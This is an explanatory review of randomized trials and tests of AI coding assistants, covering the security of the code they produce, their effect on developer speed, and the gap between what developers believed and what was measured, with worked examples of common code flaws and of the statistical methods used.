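# Randomized trials of AI coding assistants: code security, speed and what developers believed

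## 2021–2022: The tools, the terms and the first evidence

AI coding assistants are tools built on language models that suggest, write or edit computer code. Since 2022 researchers have measured their effects in randomized trials, which assign the tool to people or tasks by chance. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues at Stanford University found that participants with an assistant wrote insecure code more often on four of five tasks than those without one, and were also more likely to believe their code was secure (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2023). Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20% (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

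### From completing lines to working alone

In 2022 an assistant was a form of autocomplete. As the developer typed, the tool sent the code around the cursor (the prompt) to a language model, which returned the text most likely to come next. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a C program that breaks off at `int main(int argc, char *`. The model will probably continue with `argv`, because that sequence is very common in C. By adding its output to the prompt and predicting again, the model could write a whole function at once. The developer could accept the suggestion, edit it or keep typing. Most of the early research concerns GitHub Copilot, which worked this way and which the code-hosting company GitHub released as a preview in June 2021.

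In 2026, coding assistants often work as agents. The developer describes what the software should do, and the agent reads the existing files, writes new code, runs and tests the program, and fixes what fails. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) let such agents take up to 500 turns per task with no human involved. The METR trial tested tools from an intermediate stage. Its developers mainly used Cursor, a code editor whose agent could already search and edit files and run commands in early 2025.

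Users of the 2022 Copilot saw each suggestion before it entered the file, usually a few lines at a time, while users of a coding agent may receive thousands of lines and check only whether the program runs. Because the developer's job changes with the tool, researchers need to retest results from one generation of assistants on the next.

### What randomization adds

Suppose six developers would take 40, 45, 50, 60, 65 and 70 minutes to do the same task, with or without an AI assistant. If they choose whether to use it, and only the three fastest do because they are keener on new tools, the users will average 45 minutes and the others 65. The assistant will appear to save 31% of the time even though it has no effect. This distortion is called a selection effect, and it arises when the people or tasks in a group differ from those left out.

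If a lottery picks the three users, the three fastest developers can still all end up with the tool, but only by luck. There are 20 ways to choose three people out of six, and only one of them puts the three fastest in the group with the tool. So if the tool does nothing, a gap this large in its favor has a probability of 1 in 20, or 0.05. This is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value is not the probability that the tool is useless. It doesn't measure the size of the effect either, since a huge study can produce a tiny p-value for a trivial difference and a small study can miss a large one.

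The speed trials measure the size of the effect as the change in completion time, which is the average time with AI allowed divided by the average time without it, minus one. A positive change means that tasks took longer with AI. If tasks average 60 minutes without AI and 72 with it, the change is 72/60 − 1, or +20%. Researchers report a confidence interval around the estimate, which is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. If a trial finds +10% with a 95% interval from −5% to +25%, its data fit a slight speedup, no effect or a considerable slowdown, so the trial doesn't prove that the tool makes no difference. The "95%" means that if the trial were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. More data narrow the interval, but halving its width takes roughly four times as many participants.

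A trial can randomize people or tasks. Perry and colleagues randomized people, and ended with 33 who had the assistant and 14 who did not. Skill, motivation and experience should be similar in both groups on average, but with only 14 people in one group, a few unusually strong programmers can skew the comparison. Becker and colleagues had each of their 16 developers list real pieces of work from a project they knew well, then randomized these tasks, using a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed for each one. A slow developer contributes slow tasks to both groups, so differences between people largely cancel out.

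Randomizing tasks also has drawbacks. Some tasks are harder than others, so the METR researchers collected the developers' time forecasts before randomizing each task and used them to adjust for difficulty. Developers may also carry what they learn from AI on one task into the next task without it. And 246 tasks from 16 people are weaker evidence about developers in general than 246 tasks from 246 people would be. Randomizing either tasks or people also doesn't control who signs up for a trial.

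### Four kinds of self-report

A self-report is anything participants say about their own work. Self-reports differ greatly in what participants must know to answer correctly, and four kinds matter here.

| Kind | Typical question | What a correct answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Time log | How long did this finished task take? | Noticing when work began and ended, and leaving out the breaks |
| Self-rating | How secure is the code you wrote? | Knowing which flaws are possible, and being able to find them in one's own code |
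| Counterfactual estimate | How much time did AI save you? | Knowing how long the work took, and how long the same work would have taken without AI |
| Forecast | How much time will AI save you on this task? | Predicting both durations before the work starts |

A researcher can check a time log against a screen recording, and a self-rating against an expert's reading of the code. Self-ratings are harder to give accurately than time logs, because a programmer who has never heard of a type of flaw will neither notice it nor feel any doubt about it. A counterfactual estimate of how long a single task would have taken without AI can't be checked, because the developer did the task only once, with AI. Researchers need many randomly assigned tasks to compare the average estimate with a measured effect. The difference between the two is the perception gap. In the METR trial, developers believed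 AI had reduced the time they took by 20%, but the measured effect was a 19% increase, a gap of 39 percentage points.

Becker and colleagues calculated the 19% in that trial from self-reported time logs, with screen recordings as a check on part of the work. The trial therefore compared people's beliefs about AI's effect with another kind of self-report. People can log their hours fairly accurately and still misjudge how AI affected those hours, so a finding that "self-reports are unreliable" is of little use without knowing which kind was tested.

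### Copilot's suggestions without a developer

The first systematic evidence on security came from testing Copilot's suggestions without users. In August 2021, during Copilot's preview, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested what the tool would suggest where mistakes were easy to make (*Asleep at the Keyboard?*, 2021). They worked mainly from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness, and its list of the 25 most dangerous. For each weakness they could test, they wrote short programs that broke off where a naive continuation could introduce it. They asked Copilot for up to 25 continuations of each program, discarded any that would not compile, and checked the rest for that one weakness. Where possible they used CodeQL, which scans code for known patterns of flaws, and otherwise they read the code themselves.

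Copilot wrote 1,689 programs for the 89 scenarios, and 40.73% were vulnerable, meaning they contained a kind of flaw an attacker might exploit. Its top-ranked suggestions were only slightly better, at 39.33%. In the main set of software scenarios, the rate was about 50% for C and 38% for Python.

One of the C scenarios called for code that turns three random decimal numbers into text. Copilot's top suggestion set aside 32 characters for each number, but Pearce and colleagues calculated that the text may need 48, including the marker that ends it. The code looks tidy and compiles, but it could write past the end of the space into neighboring memory. The researchers counted the flawed pattern and left open whether anyone could exploit it in practice.

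They also varied a single prompt to see how the changes affected the security of the suggestions. The task was a database query, and the weakness was SQL injection, which lets an attacker run database commands through an input field. With the original prompt, 6 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable. With a safely written database function higher up in the file, none of 18 were, compared with 17 of 18 when that function was unsafe. Adding a comment that asked for the work to be done "in a secure manner" gave 10 of 25, no improvement, although with so few samples the difference between 6 and 10 could easily be chance. These results fit a tool that continues code in the most likely way, reproducing practices from the surrounding code and from the public code it was trained on, including outdated ones.

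The 40% figure applies to prompts that the researchers chose because a flaw was possible, so it is not a general error rate for Copilot, though it has often been used as one. Sandoval and colleagues cite work by Siddiq and colleagues that ran a different scanner over Copilot's answers to ordinary programming exercises and found certain weaknesses in around 2%. Pearce and colleagues could have counted too few flaws, because they ignored all but the one each scenario targeted, or too many, because CodeQL may sometimes have flagged safe code. They also did not check whether the code worked as intended.

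The study's main limitation was that it had no human baseline. Asare and colleagues later provided a partial one, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code. They tested Copilot in situations where human developers had introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ programs. Copilot reproduced the flaw more often than the fix, but less consistently than a human would. The comparison is biased against the humans, because the situations were chosen on the basis that a human had already introduced a vulnerability.

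Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated the Python scenarios with a newer version of Copilot. The vulnerable share fell from 36.54% to 27.25%, though some scenarios got worse. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested 32 models from seven families and found that newer ones write safer code. Among the newest flagship models, however, 13% to 28% of single attempts still produced code that worked but failed the security test. The agents that Wu and colleagues tested completed 73.6% to 91.3% of their tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1%. Those tasks came from real vulnerabilities and favored difficult ones, so these results also don't show how often everyday code is insecure.

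### Feeling productive

GitHub marketed Copilot on speed, and its own researchers studied the question by surveying users. For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) emailed 17,420 users of the Copilot preview in February and March 2022 and matched 2,047 replies to records of how those people had used the tool. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged the answers into one score for perceived productivity. For several statements, respondents had to estimate how they would have done without Copilot. These included "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot" and a statement that the code was better than the respondent would have written alone.

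The acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that a user accepts, predicted the score better than any other usage measure. The correlation was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce a correlation this strong. But the relationship was weak, with acceptance rate accounting for about 6% of the variation between respondents (0.24 squared).

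The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged ten minutes later did not correlate with how productive developers felt, although the researchers had expected the fate of accepted code to matter more. Ziegler and colleagues reason that a rough suggestion can be as useful as a perfect one if it gives the developer something to tinker with. Developers may instead credit the tool when they accept a suggestion and overlook the time they later spend fixing it. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody measured how long the work took.

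The study also had no comparison group. The respondents had joined a free preview and agreed to receive emails, and only about 12% of those contacted gave a usable reply, so people who disliked Copilot may well be missing. Even among the respondents, easier work could raise both the acceptance rate and how productive people felt. The researchers write that they could investigate only correlation, and that perceived productivity is not necessarily actual productivity. They cite a small experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues (24 participants, according to Sandoval and colleagues) in which most people preferred Copilot although it did not save a statistically significant amount of time.

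Later surveys have continued to find that developers can be satisfied with AI assistants that save them little time. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of the engineers who answered were satisfied with Copilot, while around 60% reported saving less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied with a saving of only 30 minutes a week. Even these savings are estimates of how much longer the work would have taken without Copilot. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed the wider literature and found favorable results more common in studies that recorded perceptions than in those that used objective measures or statistical tests.

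As of early 2022, Pearce and colleagues had tested code generated without developers' involvement, and a survey had questioned developers but measured no outcomes. Sandoval and colleagues describe the test as covering an "autopilot" mode, in which the model writes everything. A real developer might reject or repair a flawed suggestion, or accept it and build on it, and developers without Copilot also write vulnerable code. Finding out whether an assistant makes a person's code less secure required giving the same assignment to people with and without one and inspecting what both groups wrote.

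## 2022: A trial with students writing C finds little added risk

In 2022 Sandoval and colleagues at New York University ran what they describe as the first randomized trial comparing the security of code written with and without an AI assistant.

The researchers recruited 105 students through two software courses and a student chat group, and randomly assigned them to an assisted group or a control group. Of these, 58 submitted code, 29 in each group. They had two weeks to write 11 functions, or self-contained pieces of a program, for a shopping list. The program kept the items in a linked list, where each item holds its data and the memory address of the next item. Students could search the internet but not ask each other for help. They received $50 even if they left functions unfinished.

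The assistant imitated Copilot, using OpenAI's Codex model. It offered a suggestion of up to about 250 characters whenever a student stopped typing for three-quarters of a second.

Sandoval and colleagues chose C because dangerous mistakes are easy to make in it. C programmers manage the computer's memory themselves, and memory errors made up about 70% of the weaknesses that Microsoft classified each year. The researchers also built traps into the assignment, such as numbering the list from one when C programmers normally count from zero. Because each student's code had many flaws, even a small trial had some chance of detecting a difference.

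### A flaw that passes the tests

One function had to turn an item into a line of text, such as "4 * apple @ $3.00 price ea", and write it into space that another part of the program had set aside. A definition near the top of the file gave the maximum length as 100 characters. A second-year student in the assisted group submitted Codex's suggestion unchanged. The code used `sprintf`, a standard C function that writes its whole output without checking whether it fits.

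For apples the text takes fewer than 30 characters, so the function works and passes the basic tests. But users choose the item names, and C doesn't automatically check that the text fits. If someone enters a name of 150 characters, `sprintf` fills the available space and then overwrites about 70 characters of whatever comes next in memory.

The effect depends on what the program keeps in the neighboring memory. In an example from *Memory Safety Vulnerabilities*, a chapter of the textbook for Berkeley's CS 161 security course, that memory records whether the user has logged in. An attacker can get in without a password by entering text that is one character too long. Few overflows are this easy to exploit, but attackers have found ways to use many others, and the textbook advises assuming that any overflow is exploitable. A simple fix is to use `snprintf`, which cuts the text off at a given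 maximum length.

Most students made this mistake, with or without the assistant. The researchers found 16 such overflows in the control group's 21 compiling versions of the function, and 26 in the assisted group's 26 compiling versions. Across all 11 functions, overflows of this type were about equally common in both groups.

Code like this compiles and works, so finding the flaws took careful reading. Three of the authors read all 58 submissions together, which took 66 person-hours. They did not know which group each submission came from, so their expectations could not influence the counts. They had rejected CodeQL, the scanner that Pearce and colleagues used, because it missed too many flaws and flagged too much safe code. Because they read as a single panel, nobody measured whether separate readers would have found the same flaws.

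### What "no more than 10% worse" means

For each student, the researchers divided the number of weaknesses by the number of lines in the functions that compiled, then averaged these rates within each group. They repeated this for functions that also passed the basic tests, and for severe weaknesses alone, which were those of a type on the list of the 25 most dangerous. Every weakness counted equally, so a missing check that would usually just crash the program could count as much as an overflow that lets an attacker take control of it.

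They then needed a test that could provide evidence of safety. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference, and a nonsignificant result does not prove that assumption. Treating it as proof is a common mistake in medicine. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, Greene and colleagues found this mistake in 59 of 88 studies from the 1990s that dealt with equivalence.

In a non-inferiority test, the starting assumption is that the new option is worse by more than a chosen margin. Sandoval and colleagues set the margin at 10%. If the control group averages 10 weaknesses per 100 lines, the starting assumption is that the assisted group's true average is above 11. To reject it, the researchers need a confidence interval for the increase that lies entirely below 10%.

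| Estimated change in weaknesses per line | Confidence interval | Conclusion with a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | −28% to +8% | Non-inferior, though a small increase remains possible |
| −10% | −32% to +12% | Inconclusive, despite the same estimate |
| +5% | +2% to +8% | Non-inferior, even though the assistant makes code less secure |

A finding of "no more than 10% worse" is thus compatible with a real increase in flaws. No trial can prove the much stronger claim of "no difference" exactly, because that would take an infinite number of participants, as Schumi and Wittes (2011) point out in *Through the looking glass*.

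Choosing the margin means judging how much extra risk is acceptable. Sandoval and colleagues used 10%, a common margin in medical research. They acknowledged that software security has no agreed threshold and published their data so that others could test different ones. Drug regulators ask for more than a customary number. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), researchers must fix the margin in advance and, for safety comparisons, explain why that increase in risk would be acceptable. For code, the acceptable increase depends on whom a breach would harm. A hospital should tolerate less extra risk than the maker of a puzzle game, and the people whose data the software holds are affected too. Since a wide margin is easier to meet, the company selling the assistant shouldn't set it alone.

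### The result per line

The assisted group had fewer weaknesses per line on all four measures. For severe weaknesses in functions that compiled, the non-inferiority test gave p = 0.04, so the researchers could reject an increase of more than 10%. In functions that passed the tests, the assisted group's average was 22% lower, but the p-value was 0.06, probably because fewer functions passed, which made the estimate less certain. Sandoval and colleagues describe both results as statistically significant, although 0.06 misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Neither result would satisfy the European Medicines Agency, which allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority.

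In their abstract, Sandoval and colleagues conclude that using language models "does not introduce new security risks". The test doesn't support such a broad claim, because it covers only one assignment and does not rule out an increase of up to 10%. In a summary on the first author's website, they write more cautiously that "at least here" the assistants do not seem to introduce "substantial" new risks.

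### Flaws per function and per student

The assistant's results look worse when flaws are counted per function instead of per line. Sandoval and colleagues report 290 severe weaknesses in the control group's 139 compiling functions, or 2.09 per function. The assisted group had 451 in 204, or 2.21 per function, which is 6% more. With 29 students in each group, the control group averaged 10.0 severe weaknesses per student and the assisted group averaged 15.6, which is 56% more.

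The increase per student is so large mainly because assisted students finished more functions, and unwritten functions add no flaws to the count. A group that writes longer functions can have fewer flaws per line but more per function. Suppose functions averaged 20 lines without the assistant and 24 with it. Then the unassisted group's 2.09 flaws per function would be 10.5 per 100 lines, and the assisted group's 2.21 would be 9.2. The assisted group would have 12% fewer flaws per line and 6% more per function. Assisted students did write more code overall, an average of 281 lines against 248. The per-line measure also gives every student equal weight, while the totals give more weight to those who finished more functions.

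Longer code has a lower rate of flaws per line even if the number of flaws is the same. The rate per function is a better guide, because every student's version of a function had to do the same job. But the 6% increase in that rate changes with how it is calculated. The rows of the researchers' table add up to different totals from the reported ones, 306 weaknesses in 169 functions and 443 in 226, which would make the increase 8%. Much of that increase arises because the assisted group's functions included a larger share of the flaw-prone ones, such as updating an item. If each of the 11 functions has equal weight, the averages are 1.82 and 1.85 weaknesses, a difference of less than 2%. Among functions that passed the tests, the assisted group's rate is 5% higher using the reported totals and 1% lower using the rows. These differences are too small and unstable to show whether the assistant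 made the code more or less secure.

### Where the flaws came from

The researchers also traced 564 flaws in the assisted group's code to their origins by comparing the final files with a log of accepted suggestions. Students had written 63% of the flaws themselves. Another 16% came from suggestions they had accepted unchanged, and 20% came from suggestions they had edited.

Codex's suggestions and the students' own code had flaws at nearly the same rate. The students wrote 60% of the lines, while suggestions supplied about 34% of the lines and 36% of the flaws. Five programs that the model wrote with no human involved also had a similar number of severe weaknesses per function, so human review apparently did little to filter out the model's mistakes.

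It is also hard to separate the students' flaws from Codex's. Sandoval and colleagues followed one mistake in detail, in which the program stores the memory address of an item's name without making its own copy. If another part of the program later frees that memory, the list still points to it, and the program may read whatever has replaced the name. This flaw, called use after free, was more common in the assisted group. Of the 24 assisted students they list with the flaw, 17 first encountered it in a suggestion. One of those 17 accepted no suggestion containing it but still ended up with it in two places, perhaps after copying the pattern by hand. When students introduced the flaw themselves, Codex often suggested it again later.

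In slides from a 2023 conference, Sandoval and colleagues state that users "blindly accept vulnerable suggestions". In their log, however, the 24 students accepted only 53 of the 230 suggestions that contained this flaw. They may have rejected the others for reasons unrelated to security.

### Dropouts, students and a single program

Of the 105 students randomized, 47 never submitted code, so the audit could not cover everyone who was randomized, which is the usual remedy for dropout. Students chose whether to finish, which can reintroduce selection effects. The assistant would look less secure than it is if it kept weaker programmers from giving up, and more secure if it drove them away. The students who finished had similar experience in both groups, though the assisted group had seven second-year students and the control group had two.

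The group sizes are also slightly uncertain. Sandoval and colleagues report 29 students in each group in most places, but 30 and 28 when they count submissions that failed to compile. In a trial this small, moving one student to the other group could raise a p-value from 0.04 to above 0.05.

Axelsson (2025) describes another weakness of non-inferiority trials in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*. If people barely use a treatment, the groups will have similar outcomes, which makes a non-inferiority trial more likely to succeed, whereas an ordinary trial would be less likely to. The assisted students still wrote most of their own code, so the result can't rule out greater harm from an assistant that people rely on more heavily.

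The participants were students, who may differ from professionals in how many flaws they write and how many they notice in suggestions, though Sandoval and colleagues cite earlier research that found no difference between students and experienced developers in security-aware coding. The researchers had also told participants that the study might measure security, among other things, and some students came from a security course. Students in both groups may therefore have been more careful than in ordinary work.

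The single assignment is a greater limitation, because the assistant's apparent effect varied even within it. For updating an item, the assisted group had 3.67 severe weaknesses per compiling function and the control group had 2.71. For finding the most expensive item, the assisted group had fewer, 0.63 against 1.00. In an appendix on their data, Sandoval and colleagues write that this variation makes it hard to say how suggestions would affect security on any other task. The result could have been different for a program with another mix of functions or in a language that manages memory automatically.

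The trial provides no evidence about whether the assistant made students overconfident. The questionnaire at the end covered their studies and programming experience, but not how secure they thought their code was. Perry and colleagues, whose tasks included one in C, did ask participants to rate the security of their code.

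## 2022–2023: Less secure code, rated as more secure

Perry and colleagues gave participants short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, then asked them how secure they thought each answer was. The researchers released their results in November 2022 and presented the final version at a security conference a year later.

The researchers recruited 54 people, mostly students at two large US universities, along with a few professional programmers from four companies. After they excluded those who quit or failed a simple question about reading code, 47 remained, of whom 40 were students. Random assignment gave each person a two-in-three chance of getting the assistant, partly because the researchers wanted to see how people used it. Similar shares of the two groups had taken a computer security course (10 of the 33 people with the assistant and 4 of the 14 without it).

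The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, a more powerful Codex model than the one in the New York University trial. Participants entered a request or some code in a separate panel, read the response and copied whatever they wanted into their own program, whereas Copilot offered suggestions as people typed. Everyone could search the internet, had up to two hours and received a $30 gift card. The instructions described the problems as "security-related", so both groups had a reason to be careful.

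### Results on five tasks

Participants received six tasks in random order, but the researchers analyzed only five. The other task, writing a function that displays a user's text in a web browser, was too vague, and many people simply opened a pop-up or wrote to the browser's log.

Two raters graded every answer for correctness and security. Their agreement on security, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 across the tasks, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they disagreed, three authors discussed the answer and the majority decided. Perry and colleagues do not report whether the raters knew which group had written the code.

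| Task | Fully secure, with AI (of 33) | Fully secure, without AI (of 14) | Insecure, with AI | Insecure, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% (7) | 43% (6) | 52% (17) | 14% (2) |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% (1) | 21% (3) | 0% | 0% |
| Open files from one directory only (Python) | 12% (4) | 29% (4) | 73% (24) | 50% (7) |
| Add a row to a SQL database (JavaScript) | 36% (12) | 50% (7) | 36% (12) | 21% (3) |
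| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% (7) | 14% (2) | 33% (11) | 43% (6) |

The remaining answers were partly secure or impossible to grade, for example because they were blank or did not run. On four of the five tasks, a smaller share of the assisted group than of the control group wrote fully secure code. But each person in the control group accounts for 7 percentage points of that group's results, so one or two people could change these comparisons considerably.

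### A directory check that looks right

In the directory task, participants had to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside `/safedir`. One participant first asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then added the restriction to the prompt. The assistant returned code that checked whether the path began with `/safedir`, and the participant submitted it.

The check correctly accepts `/safedir/report.txt` and rejects `/home/anna/diary.txt`. But it also accepts `/safedir/../home/anna/diary.txt`, because that path begins with `/safedir`. Two dots in a path mean "go up one level", so the operating system opens `/home/anna/diary.txt`.

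Symbolic links cause a similar problem. A symbolic link is an entry in a directory that points to a file or directory elsewhere. If `/safedir/notes` links to the diary, its path contains no dots and looks harmless, yet opening it opens the diary. Comparing the text of the paths can't reveal this, because only the file system records where the link leads.

A secure function first finds the file's real location, for instance with Python's `os.path.realpath`, which follows symbolic links and removes the dots, and then checks whether that location is inside `/safedir`. The raters called an answer partly secure if it handled either the dots or the links, and insecure if it handled neither. According to Perry and colleagues, people who got this right tended to already know about the first step or to find it while searching the internet. The assisted group missed symbolic links significantly more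 often (p = 0.019).

### Ciphers, signatures and databases

The groups differed most on encryption, where about half of the assisted group wrote insecure code. Some used trivial ciphers that replace each letter with another. In lecture slides, Perry and colleagues show the code the assistant produced when the prompt repeated the task's wording. It combined each character of the message with one character of the key, repeating the key when it ran out. The output looks scrambled and decrypts correctly, but codebreakers could defeat such ciphers long before computers existed.

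A less obvious mistake involved authentication. Some ciphers produce a short tag with the encrypted message so that the recipient can detect tampering. One participant received code that used such a cipher but did not return the tag, and assumed that the tag was unnecessary.

In the signing task, the function had to produce a digital signature, which shows that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The method, ECDSA, normally needs a fresh random number for each signature, and a predictable number can expose the key. The most common error in the assisted group was using a library with an unsafe source of randomness. The documentation for some of these libraries includes security warnings. According to the slides, the control group visited the documentation, while the assisted group relied on the assistant.

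That explanation doesn't fit the signing results well. The raters graded an answer as partly secure if its only flaw was unsafe randomness, and 9 of the 14 controls received that grade, about the same share as in the assisted group (20 of 33). Reading documentation may have helped the three controls who wrote secure signatures, but it didn't keep most of the others from using unsafe randomness. The raters also could not grade 12 of the 33 assisted answers, compared with 2 of the 14 control answers.

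For the database task, the assistant often built the command by joining pieces of text, such as `"INSERT INTO STUDENTS VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")"`. The single quotes mark the start and end of the name. If the name itself contains one, as O'Brien does, the database treats it as the end of the name and tries to interpret the rest as part of the command. An attacker can exploit this by entering a name that contains a command. A prepared statement prevents the attack by sending the command and the values separately.

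The C task was to turn integers into text with commas, such as 7000000 into "7,000,000". The assistant often replied in JavaScript or Go instead of C, and no participant copied its output directly. Some participants also solved an easier problem, for example by leaving out the commas, which gave them fewer chances to make a security mistake. Perry and colleagues found no large difference in overall security, although the assisted group introduced more integer overflows, which occur when a result is too large for the space reserved for it. The assistant's code sometimes made negative numbers positive by multiplying them by −1. But a typical C integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest number has no positive counterpart, and multiplying it by −1 usually gives the same negative number.

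The unclear result in C is consistent with the New York University trial, which found little added risk in that language. Sandoval, the trial's first author, writes in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026) that the answer "could flip" for server-side web code, where other kinds of flaws dominate.

### How secure participants thought their code was

For each task, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I think I solved this task securely." The assisted group's average rating was higher than the control group's on all five tasks, although the assisted group had written fully secure code less often on four of them.

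Perry and colleagues report no statistical tests for these differences in belief. The consistency across tasks is less convincing because the same 14 people served as controls in every comparison. A few unusually modest people, placed in that group by chance, could have lowered its average on all five tasks. Still, this comparison includes everyone in the analysis, whether or not their code was secure, so it is the best evidence that the assistant itself made people more confident.

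The researchers also compared only the people whose answers were insecure. On the encryption task, those with the assistant rated the security of their answers at 3.5 on average, and those without it at 2.0. This is the trial's most direct evidence of overconfidence, but only two people without the assistant received the lowest security grade on that task, so the 2.0 is the average of two ratings, or of six if the researchers counted partly secure answers as insecure.

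Comparing only insecure answers also loses some of the benefit of randomization, because participants were randomly assigned to use the assistant but not to write insecure code. Suppose the assistant led some competent, confident programmers to submit insecure code when they would otherwise have written secure code. They would raise the average rating among insecure answers in the assisted group, while similar programmers in the control group would write secure code and be left out of the comparison. The difference between 3.5 and 2.0 could then arise even if the assistant changed nobody's confidence.

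Participants with the assistant also rated how much they trusted it to produce secure code. On the directory task, trust averaged 4.0 among those with insecure answers and 1.5 among those with secure ones. On the signing task the averages were 3.53 and 1.0, but only one person in the assisted group wrote a fully secure signature, so the 1.0 is apparently a single rating. The researchers report no statistical tests for these differences either. Perhaps distrust made people check the code more carefully, or perhaps people who knew more about security both distrusted the assistant and wrote more secure code.

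Some participants explained why they trusted the assistant. One said, "Yes I trust [the AI], it used library functions." This reason has some merit because libraries are usually safer than homemade cryptography, but it doesn't help if the library itself is unsafe. Another participant, unsure whether the key had to be a prime number, planned to test the code later and trusted the AI "for now". But testing doesn't always reveal security flaws. One participant tested a signature function from the assistant and submitted it when it passed, although it was insecure.

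A security rating of 3.5 can't be checked against a correct value, as an estimate of time saved can. The evidence of misperception in the Stanford trial is that participants with the assistant wrote less secure code than those without it but rated their code as more secure. If both differences are real, anyone relying on the self-ratings would have concluded that the assistant improved security when it reduced it.

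### Whether the difference in security is significant

Perry and colleagues write in the final paper's abstract that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". The abstract of a workshop version has the same sentence without "significantly". The final paper's main statistical analysis supports the more cautious wording.

To combine the five tasks, the researchers classified answers as secure or insecure. Partly secure answers varied in severity, so their classification depended on the task. For example, they counted as secure in the encryption and directory tasks but as insecure in the signing task. Excluding answers that nobody could grade, 46 of 134 answers (34%) were secure in the assisted group and 29 of 58 (50%) in the control group.

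The odds of a secure answer (secure answers divided by insecure ones) were 46 to 88, or 0.52, with the assistant and 29 to 29, or 1, without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.52, where 1 would mean no difference.

The researchers used logistic regression to estimate the odds ratio while adjusting for security courses, student status and years of programming. The natural logarithm of the odds ratio was −0.63, with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 0.33. This converts to an odds ratio of about 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.28 to 1.02. If half of all answers would be secure without the assistant, this interval corresponds to between 22% and 50% secure with it. The data are consistent with both a severe loss of security and no loss (p = 0.056).

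The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the 192 answers came from at most 47 people, and someone who knows about security is likely to do well on several tasks. Perry and colleagues describe no adjustment for this.

They also ran the regression separately for each task, this time correcting for the number of tests. If an assistant has no effect, five independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings called significant. It ranks the p-values and sets a different threshold for each. With five tests, the thresholds rise in steps of 0.01, from 0.01 for the lowest p-value to 0.05 for the highest.

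| Task | p-value for the assistant's effect | Threshold after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| Signing | 0.166 | 0.02 |
| C text | 0.254 | 0.03 |
| SQL database | 0.279 | 0.04 |
| Directory | 0.562 | 0.05 |

None of the five effects passes. Encryption comes closest and would have been significant as the only test.

The researchers' significant results for individual tasks come from simpler comparisons of percentages, which don't adjust for background and have no reported correction for multiple testing. They also tested different outcomes on different tasks, using the share of fully secure answers for signing (p = 0.039), the share of insecure answers for encryption (p = 0.017), and a single type of mistake for the directory task. When the same kind of test is applied to the share of fully secure answers on every task, only signing has a p-value below 0.05.

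Even that result is fragile, because only four people wrote secure signatures, three of them in the control group. If those four would have succeeded with or without the assistant, random assignment would put at least three of them among the 14 controls about 7% of the time. This exact calculation gives a p-value of 0.07, compared with 0.039 from the researchers' test, which is less reliable with such small numbers. The same method gives about 0.02 for insecure encryption answers, so that result is stronger.

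A more basic problem with the SQL result is that the paper gives two different figures for the control group. Perry and colleagues write that 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the control group wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, a significant difference (p = 0.041). But the detailed percentages in their table give 21% for the control group, or three people instead of one. Only the higher figure fits their other numbers, because seven of the 14 controls wrote secure answers and four wrote answers that nobody could grade, which leaves three. With three instead of one, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.32, which is not significant.

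The 7% may be left over from an earlier round of grading. In their slides, Perry and colleagues say that 64% of controls, or nine people, wrote secure SQL code. If four other answers were ungradable, that would leave one control, or 7%, with vulnerable code. If the 7% does come from that earlier grading, the researchers later changed two grades in the table but didn't update the sentence about injection.

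The trial therefore provides some evidence, strongest for encryption, that the assistant made code less secure. It does not establish how large the effect was or whether it extended to all four tasks. The overall effect narrowly misses statistical significance even before adjusting for repeated answers from the same people, though its confidence interval includes a reduction of more than two-thirds in the odds of secure code.

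### Prompts, copying and edits

The researchers logged every prompt and response in the assisted group. For each answer they calculated the edit distance, a measure of how many characters someone would have to change to turn the assistant's closest output into the submitted code. They conclude that 87% of secure answers "required significant edits", which would be 27 of the 31 fully secure answers.

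This suggests that people had to improve the assistant's code to make it secure, but a participant who ignored the assistant and wrote the function alone would also submit code with a large edit distance from its output. In the C task, nobody copied the assistant's output directly, yet seven people wrote secure answers. Some of the "edits" may therefore be code that never came from the assistant.

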